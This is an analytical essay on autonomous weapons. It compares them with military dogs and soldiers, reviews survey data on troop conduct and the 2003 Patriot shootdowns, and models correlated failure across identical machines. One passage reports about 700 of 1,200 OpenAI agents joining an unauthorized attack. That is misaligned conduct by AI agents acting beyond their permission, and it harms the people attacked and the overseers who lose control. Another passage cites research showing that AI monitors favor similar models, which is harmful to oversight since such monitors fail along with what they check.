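A handler can misuse a dog that is under his control. The Army's 1993 regulation listed control of prisoners of war among the uses for dogs but had no specific rules for it. A decade later, American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq used dogs under their control to terrify detainees, and courts-martial convicted two of the handlers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2011) forbids using dogs to threaten or coerce detainees for interrogation, and requires rules on force for each specific use of a dog. These safeguards have to restrain people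 because a dog will not refuse an order for being cruel, and neither will a machine that has no rule against obeying such orders.

### Crootof on animal combatants

Crootof considers animals "in many ways" the best analogy for autonomous weapons. Animals act independently and sometimes unpredictably, can't learn the law of armed conflict, and can't form the intent that a war crime requires. Armies compensate by training them extensively and limiting their use.

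But the law offers almost no guidance on military animals. Crootof finds only one reference to animals in armed conflict in all the treaties of international humanitarian law, a ban on booby traps attached to animals or their carcasses. The Geneva Conventions were written on the assumption that only people can belong to armed forces. When the Taliban announced in 2014 that they had captured a British military dog, a spokesman promised that they were not mistreating it, but the dog had no right to prisoner-of-war treatment. It is also unclear who would be liable if a dog mistakenly carried explosives under a school bus, although one scholar Crootof cites would hold the handler responsible. She concludes that the lack of rules suggests states may do as they wish.

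She also argues that comparing machines with animals, like comparing them with soldiers, misleads by overstating the machines' independence. Animals and machines differ less in this respect than she suggests, because leashing a dog has much the same effect as switching a drone to a mode in which a person approves each attack. A more important difference, which she mentions in a footnote, is that a machine's abilities can expand dramatically, since it can practice in millions of simulations and download what other machines have learned. A dog changes little in the month after it passes its test, but a drone may have new software by then.

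In her shorter article for Just Security, Crootof defines animal combatants as animals that actively take part in hostilities, which excludes those in supporting roles, such as sentries. The anti-tank dogs meet this definition, but a dog guarding an air base and a dolphin looking for mines do not. The animals most like autonomous weapons are therefore the ones that armies controlled worst, and those that armies control well mostly serve in supporting roles.

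### How far the precedent reaches

Armies have long used patrol dogs with little protest, which refutes the sweeping objection that an army must never let force depend on a creature that can't understand the law. But this practice doesn't show that judgment, conscience and accountability are unnecessary, because the handler supplies all three. He decides whether the person running away is a threat, he can refuse to release the dog, and a court can punish him if he releases it wrongly.

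This arrangement requires many handlers. The Air Force wants each handler to have one dog and never allows more than two. An army that supervised 1,000 autonomous guns in the same way would need at least 500 handlers close to the guns, before allowing for shifts, which would remove much of the reason for buying them. Advocates of these weapons hope that one person can supervise dozens of them, or that they can operate without any contact, but no army has used patrol dogs in either way.

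Mistakes with a gun also do more serious harm. If a handler wrongly sends a dog after ten drivers, ten people may need stitches or surgery, but a gun that makes the same ten mistakes may kill most of the drivers. The error rate an army tolerates in its dogs is therefore no guide to how many mistakes it should tolerate from a gun.

The animals that were meant to kill or burn without a handler nearby are a weak precedent for defenders to cite. The anti-tank dogs were a desperate measure in a war the Soviet Union was losing at the time, and the bats never reached Japan. Critics can't cite these cases as proof that armies reject independent killing on principle, because King canceled the bat bomb for being late.

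In the night checkpoint case, the precedent would support using a machine to stop a car without killing the driver, if a soldier standing beside the machine released it against that particular car and could call it off before it got there. A robot that drove out and blocked the road might meet these conditions, but the autonomous gun would not.

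## Whether machines are held to a higher standard than soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons complain that critics accept military patrol dogs that may bite without a command and soldiers who sometimes shoot the wrong people, but reject a machine as soon as it makes a mistake. Whether this is a double standard depends on what each side compares the machine with.

### Four standards

Suppose a drone that hunts armored vehicles strikes a farmer's combine harvester. People could judge the strike by any of four standards.

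| Standard | The strike is a failure if | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfection | The drone hit anything but a lawful target | Some critics of autonomous weapons, but no rule of IHL |
| The average soldier | Drones make this mistake more often than soldiers with the same task | Many defenders of autonomous weapons, but no rule of IHL |
| The reasonable commander | A sensible commander with the same information would not have launched the drone there | IHL, to people who plan or decide on attacks |
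| The best available alternative | Another feasible weapon or method would have gained a similar advantage with less harm to civilians | IHL, to people who choose how to attack |

IHL applies the last two standards to people and none of the four to the weapon itself. A weapon only has to pass the undemanding test Crootof described, and a drone can pass it and still hit the harvester.

Lawyers trace the reasonable commander standard partly to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction because it judged his decision by what he knew at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that under the "Rendulic Rule", courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted.

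This rule can make the law seem stricter about machines than about soldiers. If tests show that the drone mistakes one harvester in 50 for a tank, the commander knows this when he launches it over farmland during the harvest. He has no such figure for his gunners. A court might therefore blame him for the drone's mistake but excuse him if a gunner made the same one, even though it would apply the same standard to both.

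### Wood's complaint about distinction

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics demand things of machines that the principle of distinction does not. For example, critics say that a machine cannot recognize surrender because it cannot read intentions. But the treaty protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", such as by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, so neither a soldier nor a machine has to guess what he is thinking. Software can recognize such gestures, and Wood says some existing systems already do.

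Wood makes a similar point about wounded enemies. The law protects a man the attacker should recognize as unable to defend himself. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before he fires. A pilot strafing the same trench can't, but that doesn't make strafing illegal. Someone who rejects a drone because it can't identify every wounded man asks more of it than of the pilot.

This works well for a drone flying high above the trench. But a small drone hovering three meters over a wounded man is in much the same position as the infantryman. Wood accepts that a weapon's distance and sensors affect how much care the law requires. An army could then try to lower its obligations by fitting poor cameras, but the duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians should prevent this if the army could feasibly have used better cameras.

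Wood's main example is an enemy command center in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there, and the target is important enough that proportionality would allow up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small drone with a gun. The drone recognizes uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians.

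Wood rejects the possible objection that the drone violates distinction because it aims at cleaners, whereas the bomb kills them only incidentally. Wood argues that the attacker directs both weapons at the same military objective and that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all. Wood concludes that, because the drone would kill fewer civilians, the law would forbid the attacker to use the bomb.

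This is convincing as long as the only alternative is a bomb. But suppose the army could also send a raiding party that would probably kill one cleaner. If feasible, the raid would be the best alternative for civilians, though lawyers disagree about how much risk to its own troops an army must accept to protect enemy civilians. The raiders would also face a stricter rule, because a soldier must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A raider who saw a woman holding a long object and fired without checking might well break the law. On Wood's account, the drone may lawfully shoot the same woman because a human made the decision earlier, at launch. In this case, Wood holds the drone to a lower standard than the soldier because Wood judges it as a weapon.

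### Heller's idealized soldier

In a 2023 article, Heller objects that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. He says no such soldier exists, and cites decades of psychological research on how bias, exhaustion, fear and anger distort decisions in combat. He thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers can.

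Heller also thinks critics overrate compassion. He argues that IHL does not require it, that its benefits in combat are much smaller than the harm done by stress and anger, and that it sometimes leads to bad outcomes.

The complaint that critics idealize soldiers is fair against anyone who cites Orwell's refusal to shoot a man holding up his trousers but omits the killings at Haditha. But people can idealize machines too. Heller compares today's soldiers with the machines he expects to be developed. Evidence that soldiers judge badly under fire doesn't show whether or when machines will judge better.

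Heller's description of autonomous weapons also narrows the difference between soldiers and machines. He says that the person who chose the kinds of targets decided to kill, and that the weapons decide nothing because they carry out targeting rules people gave them. If so, human bias still affects who dies. An engineer at a desk isn't frightened or exhausted, which is an advantage. But an official who assumes that any young man near a roadside bomb is an enemy can write that assumption into the rules, and the machine will apply it even though it has no emotions.

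Bo's objection that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate also applies here. Even if some armies replace soldiers outright, as Heller replied, an army usually has options besides a soldier alone or a machine alone. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 3 of 100 engagements, machines in 2, and soldiers who get warnings from the same software in 1. The machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers alone but more than soldiers who get the warnings, so an army would need a further reason to use it alone, such as jamming or a shortage of troops.

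Heller would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with what he calls "meaningful human certification". Anyone certifying a weapon this way would need to know how often it errs and how often soldiers do.

### The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could behave better than real soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. Part of his evidence is a survey that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) conducted in Iraq.

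The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between late August and early October 2006. It had surveyed troops in Iraq before, but this was the first time it included Marines or asked about ethics. Commanders in Iraq had requested the ethics questions to improve training, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat.

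According to figures published by Human Rights First, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group agreed that troops should treat them all as insurgents. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that more than a third of the troops said torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life.

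A medical article by Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, gives further results for the soldiers.

| What soldiers reported in 2006 | Share |
|---|---|
| They had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces | 37% |
| They had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% |
| They had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% |
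| Members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% |
| They would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% |
| They would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% |

The published figures don't all agree. The Associated Press put the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian at a little more than half, not 44 percent. According to the survey report, as quoted by JURIST, 10 percent of soldiers and Marines had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 13 percent of soldiers for unnecessary property damage alone. An argument that depended on the exact percentages would therefore be weak.

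The survey is good evidence that many troops in hard-fought areas held attitudes their own army condemned, but weaker evidence of what they did. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That was too generous, since some troops reported hitting or kicking people. But a soldier who says he wouldn't report a comrade may never have harmed anyone himself.

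The survey's figures could be too low because soldiers feared punishment, even though their answers were anonymous. The figures could also be higher than the average for all troops in Iraq, because the team chose units that had seen heavy combat. Each soldier also had to judge for himself whether he had acted "unnecessarily."

The main problem for Arkin's purpose is that none of these figures measures how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. They concern abuse and the willingness to report it, but many wrongful killings are honest mistakes. A machine that never abused a prisoner could still mistake a family car for a car bomb more often than soldiers do.

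Warner and colleagues also show that soldiers' conduct may be easier to improve than the comparison assumes. A 2007 survey found similar results, so a general in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his troops. Leaders showed their subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed the clips with them for 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers compared surveys of about 400 soldiers from one brigade before the training and about 400 a few months after. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6 to 64.4 percent. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

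The study was not a randomized trial, and soldiers who had just heard what their leaders expected might have changed their answers without changing their behavior. However, the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which should have made its results worse. If the training worked, the average soldier's conduct is not a fixed standard, and an army that can more than halve some kinds of misconduct with a 90-minute discussion should compare its machines with soldiers who have had that discussion.

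Another result supports Heller. Intense combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment, while post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers accounted for combat. Prolonged combat would not make a machine more likely to mistreat people, though it might have that effect on the machine's commander.

### What field data could show

Armies do not usually publish the share of engagements in which their soldiers attack the wrong target, and they publish even less about autonomous weapons. It is often unclear which attacks to count as autonomous. Heller notes that both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can attack without human intervention, but outsiders do not know whether those drones ever operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises them.

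The Patriot air defense system is a partial exception. In about a dozen engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. That is a poor record, but there were too few engagements to establish a reliable error rate. Human crews were also operating the batteries, so the mistakes cannot be attributed to the machine alone.

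Even good records from a small war would leave much uncertainty. If observers watched soldiers in 100 engagements and found three wrongful attacks, the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3 and 2 percent, they would need to observe about 3,800 engagements each by soldiers and machines. The soldiers and machines would have to face similar enemies in similar places. Investigators would also have to find out who the dead were, which is hard when a unit has a reason to list them all as enemies.

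Trials can supply some of the missing data for machines, since testers can stage thousands of engagements in which they know the right answer. They could put soldiers through the same trials, although people who know they are in no danger may shoot more carefully than they would in battle. For most tasks, there is not yet enough evidence to say whether machines make fewer or more mistakes than soldiers.

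### Whether the public tolerates machine errors less

Defenders sometimes blame the double standard on the public, which they think forgives soldiers but not robots. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) found in a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans that support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated systems. Many people were averse to the weapons at first but quickly came to favor them when told that the weapons were less likely to misidentify targets, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of being killed by a machine had little effect.

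The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting errors changed opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

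These results don't fit the idea that the public demands perfection. Anyone who found all machine errors intolerable would not change their mind on learning that machines err less often than soldiers. The initial aversion might reflect a guess that machines make more mistakes. To test for a double standard directly, researchers could tell everyone that soldiers hit the wrong target in 3 of 100 attacks and give different groups different figures for machines. If support split evenly between soldiers and machines when both figures were 3, people would be applying the same standard to both. If it split evenly only when the machines' figure was 1, they would be requiring machines to make a third as many mistakes.

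What researchers choose to tell participants can also affect the results. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter objected that an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz tested, apart from the baseline, only conditions favorable to the weapons, such as protecting soldiers' lives, and left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Similarly, the later experiments show how people would respond if they believed that machines misidentified fewer targets, but they can't show that real machines do.

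People don't always condemn machines more than humans after harm has occurred. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, participants thought that humans deserved more punishment than machines. But what a machine is called can affect how much people blame it. The University of Essex news release *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) reports that researchers led by Rael Dawtry found that people blamed even simple factory machines more when they were described as "autonomous robots" instead of "machines".

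### Three wrongful attacks or twenty

Error rates can mislead if machines fight more often than soldiers. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 3 of 100 engagements and machines in 2 of 100, but the machines engage ten times as often. Soldiers would then make three wrongful attacks in the time that machines make 20. The machines would be a third less likely to err in each engagement but would make almost seven times as many wrongful attacks over the same period, so their defenders and critics could both cite accurate figures.

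Which figure matters depends on what the army would have done without the machines.

| Without machines, soldiers would have completed | Their wrongful attacks | The machines' wrongful attacks | Effect of using machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 engagements, over a longer time | 30 | 20 | 10 fewer |
| 667 engagements | 20 | 20 | None |
| 100 engagements | 3 | 20 | 17 more |

If the army would have fought the same 1,000 engagements anyway, the lower error rate saves people. If it fights the extra 900 only because machines make them cheap and keep its own troops safe, the total number of errors matters more, because most of the people wrongly attacked would not otherwise have been attacked. Keeping that total at three across 1,000 engagements would require an error rate of 0.3 percent.

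The machines also make 980 rightful attacks, compared with the soldiers' 97. If the extra attacks end the war a year earlier or stop an army from destroying a town, they could prevent far more than 17 wrongful deaths. They probably won't if they only hit more minor targets. The additional targets may also be harder to identify. The machines might make only one mistake in the first 100 engagements, when they attack obvious tanks, and 19 in the other 900.

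IHL does little to settle this, because it requires each attack to be proportionate but sets no limit on the total. Each of the 1,000 engagements could be lawful when the commander authorized it. A government would have to consider the total separately when deciding how many machines to send and which targets were worth attacking. Software is already increasing the number of available targets, as the US military's reported use of a chatbot against Iran suggests, though people could still decide which to strike.

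Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to start wars, because fewer of their own soldiers will die. He thinks critics understate this objection, since weapons that kill fewer civilians also remove a reason for restraint. But he adds that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect, so he sees it as an objection to modern warfare more than to autonomous weapons. The problem still remains for anyone who defends the machines by their low error rate. If wars became twice as common, the machines would have to halve the civilian deaths in each one to keep the total the same.

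### When a stricter standard is justified

An army has good reason to demand a lower error rate from machines than from soldiers if using machines would add a large number of engagements, or if it is uncertain how well they will perform in combat. If soldiers erred in 3 percent of engagements and a machine erred in 2 percent of trials, the army might still insist on 1 percent in trials before replacing the soldiers, because the enemy will try to deceive the machine in ways that the testers did not. The army could relax the requirement as it gained experience.

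A stricter standard for machines also makes sense when no friendly life is at risk. Armies tolerate some mistaken shootings because a soldier who waits too long may die. An unmanned gun can wait until the target is more certain, and the army may lose only the gun. This reason doesn't apply if the gun is guarding twenty sleeping soldiers, because waiting too long could get them killed.

There are two other sound reasons for a higher standard. Identical machines can share a software fault, and a machine's mistake may leave nobody to question about the decision to fire. A lower error rate only partly compensates for these problems. The right response may be to demand better aim and also to limit how many machines run the same software or require an investigation of every wrongful attack.

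Other reasons for holding machines to a higher standard are unsound. IHL does not require perfection from soldiers, so a single mistake can't show that machines are unlawful. Whether the manufacturer calls its product a robot doesn't matter either, although the name may affect how much people blame the product. A critic who says that machines must do better because soldiers feel compassion has to show that compassion prevents more wrongful attacks than anger and fear cause.

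A machine's mistakes can look stupid, but that justifies a stricter standard only if they are harder to predict and prevent than a soldier's. A soldier would seldom confuse a mop with a rifle in good light, so a drone that kills a cleaner for this reason seems worse than a frightened soldier who shoots one after a sudden movement, although the harm is the same. Once a commander knows that the drone confuses mops with rifles, he can keep it out of office buildings, but he may not know which of his soldiers will panic.

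## Correlated failure in identical machines

If one drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, every drone with the same software may make the same mistake until somebody discovers the flaw. This is correlated failure, in which many units fail together from a common cause. The critics' remaining objection to premise 4 of the delegation argument is that soldiers differ from one another, which partly protects an army from such failures.

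Suppose gunners at a hundred checkpoints each see a pickup truck carrying an irrigation pipe, which looks a little like a rocket launcher. One gunner grew up on a farm and recognizes the pipe. Another is new and waits for his sergeant. A third fires because a similar truck attacked his last post. A few gunners may shoot, but for different reasons. If a hundred automated guns run the same program instead, and it mistakes the pipe for a launcher in evening light, it will probably do so at every checkpoint where the light and the angle are similar.

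### The same average with a different spread

Let *N* be the number of units, *p* the chance that each one fails on a given night, and *r* the correlation between any two of them. If *r* is 0, one unit's failure says nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, either all of them fail or none do. The expected number of failures is *Np* whatever *r* is, but the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

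*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each unit by itself contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, which gives the first part. The part in brackets comes from the pairs, because each of a unit's *N* − 1 partners adds *r* times that amount. The standard deviation is the square root of the total.

For 100 guns that each fail on 2 percent of nights, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | Expected failures per night | Standard deviation | What the commander sees |
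|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | A few failures on most nights; ten or more on fewer than one night in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | Many quiet nights and some bad ones |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | No failures on 98 percent of nights; all 100 guns fail on the other 2 percent |

A test that measured only the average error rate would give all three fleets the same score.

A commander needs to know how many guns could fail at once, and the correlation alone does not show this. Suppose a fleet of 100 guns meets fog on about one night in six, and each gun has a 12 percent chance of failing in fog and never fails on a clear night. The correlation is about 0.1. It is also about 0.1 for a second fleet of 100 in which each gun normally fails 1.8 percent of the time, but a hidden fault disables all of them together on one night in 490. An army could prepare for a dozen failures on foggy nights. It would have much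 more trouble with the second fleet, which might perform well for a year before every gun failed at once.

Correlation also makes a good record less informative. If the correlation between guns is *r*, a night's results from *N* guns give about as much information as results from *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent guns. For 100 guns, that is about nine independent guns if *r* is 0.1 and one if *r* is 1.

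Correlation can be better when a single wrongful shot could start a war, because the commander then mainly wants nights with no failures. At least one gun fails on about 87 percent of nights if the guns are independent, but on only 2 percent if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation is worst where an army can tolerate a few errors but not a hundred, as when the guns protect a whole front or stand on roads full of civilians.

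### Scharre on the damage before anyone intervenes

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons, made correlated failure central to his case for caution. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumes that a weapon normally works lawfully and asks what happens when it doesn't. He defines the weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, targets, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long a person takes to notice the fault and stop it.

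He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that asked a person to approve each strike might also hit a wrong target, but the person could then refuse to approve the next strike. A fully autonomous drone could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

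Scharre then adds up the damage across all weapons of the same type, because a flaw in one is likely to be in every copy. Suppose 50 autonomous drones mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones, and each fires a missile every ten minutes. If headquarters takes half an hour to notice and recall them, they will have fired 150 missiles at their own side.

A correlated failure may have an ordinary cause. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testers had not found out what the software would do there.

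Scharre contrasts this with human mistakes, which he calls "idiosyncratic". He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how closely soldiers' errors are correlated. His main comparison is also between autonomous weapons and weapons that need a person's approval, so it supports keeping that person more directly than using soldiers instead of machines. The person is a useful safeguard only if their errors differ from the machine's.

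### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defense system trusted its software too much. The Patriot's radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky, and the system can fire automatically or with an operator's approval. Crews used it to destroy Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly jets.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defense. Both airmen died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes:

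- Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's automatic system for identifying itself as friendly had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
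- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down near Karbala on April 2, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the cause differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war. It found that two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident.

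Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, gives another explanation in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that after the first shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The system then reported a missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered the batteries to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the jet, which happened to be nearby.

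If Central Command was right, the three reports agreed partly because people with similar equipment were influencing one another, much as may have happened in Ramos's firefight. If Hawley was right, a safeguard that commanders had introduced days earlier failed because an officer did not know, or forgot, which mode the system was in. In both accounts, the people present did not provide an independent check.

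An example illustrates the value of that independence. Suppose Patriot units observed friendly aircraft two million times, the computer misclassified one in 10,000, and the identification signal failed to correct one in 100 of those errors. That would leave two misclassified aircraft. The expected number of shootdowns would be two if operators always trusted the computer, compared with 0.02 if they caught 99 percent of the remaining errors. These rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, estimated that the real observations numbered in the millions. It counted 41,000 allied flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and it criticized a largely automatic procedure whose operators had learned to trust the software.

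The Patriot cases are weaker evidence of a mass failure. About 60 Patriot units took part in the war, and nearly all of them never fired at a friendly aircraft. Shared software and training gave many units the same weakness, but it led to deaths only when combined with a particular flight path, a broken signal or interference. The cases support Scharre's claim that copies share faults, but they don't show that a fault will make a whole fleet fail at the same moment.

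### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on two public sets of test results and a task of screening job applicants. In one of the sets, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

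Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers favored models similar to itself. This gives some support to Kolt's worry that an AI monitor could fail in the same way as the system it monitors.

These studies used written questions, not pictures of tanks. The 60 percent figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula, which concerns whether they fail together at all. The studies still give reason to doubt that two weapons will fail independently just because different companies made them.

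AI agents can fail in large numbers without all failing. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorized attack. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 2 percent, about 24 would have taken part. If their behavior had been perfectly correlated, either all of them would have joined or none would have.

We can't infer the correlation from the count, because it comes from a single episode. Each agent may have had a 58 percent chance of joining in that situation regardless of what the others did, or the agents' choices may have been linked, in which case another group of 1,200 might have produced almost no attackers. An army would need to watch many separate groups to find out. Even with 500 agents staying out, 700 attackers can do a great deal of harm.

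### Soldiers who fail together

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers' errors are correlated too. One shot at a tense checkpoint can make a whole squad open fire. An army may also teach all its soldiers the same bad habit. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky.

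*Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) defends autonomous weapons for air combat and for strikes on planned targets. Trsek, a US Air Force officer, describes how two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. A radar plane's crew knew about the helicopters but did not tell the pilots, who flew past to look at them and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Trsek thinks a machine with better optics and an image library might have done better, though he admits it could have made the same mistake.

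In another of Trsek's cases, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988, and his ship shot it down, killing 290 people. His mistake alone was enough, because the rest of the crew worked under his orders. A general's false belief can spread through a whole division in the same way.

This reply shows that the correlation among soldiers' failures is not zero, and a small correlation matters in a large force. But it doesn't show that soldiers' failures are as correlated as those of copies of one program. Panic usually spreads among people who can see or hear one another, while a software fault can affect guns that have no contact with one another, even in different countries. A criminal order can reach a whole army, but it passes through people who may choose not to carry it out, as several officers near Kafr Qasim did. Nobody seems to have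 measured the correlation for soldiers and machines doing the same task, so the size of the difference is a guess.

The reply also creates a problem for defenders who want a person to supervise the machines. If officers with the same training can share a blind spot, a hundred supervisors from one school may all overlook the same software fault.

### Repairing every copy at once

Another reply is that engineers who find a fault in one machine can correct it in all of them, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one at a time and some will forget the lesson. Trsek notes that people and machines can both be "reprogrammed" after an error, though he concedes that a machine's misreading of the rules of engagement could have widespread effects before it is corrected. Uniformity also lets a commander have every gun set to hold fire below 99 percent confidence, but no order could make a hundred soldiers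 equally cautious.

However, somebody must first notice the fault, find its cause, and write, test and deliver a correction. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes a US General Accounting Office report that attributed the failure to a software fault, which made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran without a restart. The Army had already written a correction, but it arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack.

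In the meantime, a commander has to either keep using the faulty machines or do without them. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

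An update can also introduce the same new fault into many machines at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An army could avoid this by updating five of its 100 guns first and watching them for a week, but the other 95 would keep the old fault during that week, and an enemy who already knew how to exploit it could attack them.

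### Mixing models in a fleet

An army could also buy several different programs. Suppose four programs each control 25 of the 100 guns and fail independently, while all the guns with the same program fail together. The expected number of failures is still two, but the standard deviation falls from 14 to 7. The chance that all 100 guns fail on the same night falls from 2 percent to about one in six million.

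The drawback for the commander is more frequent small failures. With four programs, the chance that at least one fails on a given night is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8 percent, so he loses at least 25 guns about four times as often as he used to lose 100. The change is still worthwhile if the remaining 75 can hold the line.

The benefit shrinks if the programs' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two programs, the standard deviation falls only to about 11. Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors among the more accurate models, so an army that chooses the four most accurate programs may get this result unintentionally. Programs from different companies may also have learned from the same photographs. If one office wrote the definition of "hostile intent" that all four companies had to follow, a mistake in that definition would affect every gun.

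Four programs also need four sets of tests. If testers need about 3,000 harmless cars to gain confidence in one program, they need about 12,000 for four. The commander also has to learn four sets of weaknesses. An army with a fixed budget might end up with four poorly tested programs instead of one good one. Mixing programs therefore makes most sense for large fleets, where a common failure would be disastrous and the extra cost per gun is small.

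A cheaper measure is to limit how many guns with the same program may be active in one area, or how many shots they may fire in total before a person has to renew their permission. If 100 guns could fire only 20 bursts between them before stopping, a shared fault could cause at most 20 wrongful bursts, whatever its source. The limit would need to work independently of the guns' software, for example through a separate device that cuts their power. It would also stop the guns during a large attack, when an army most wants them to keep firing.

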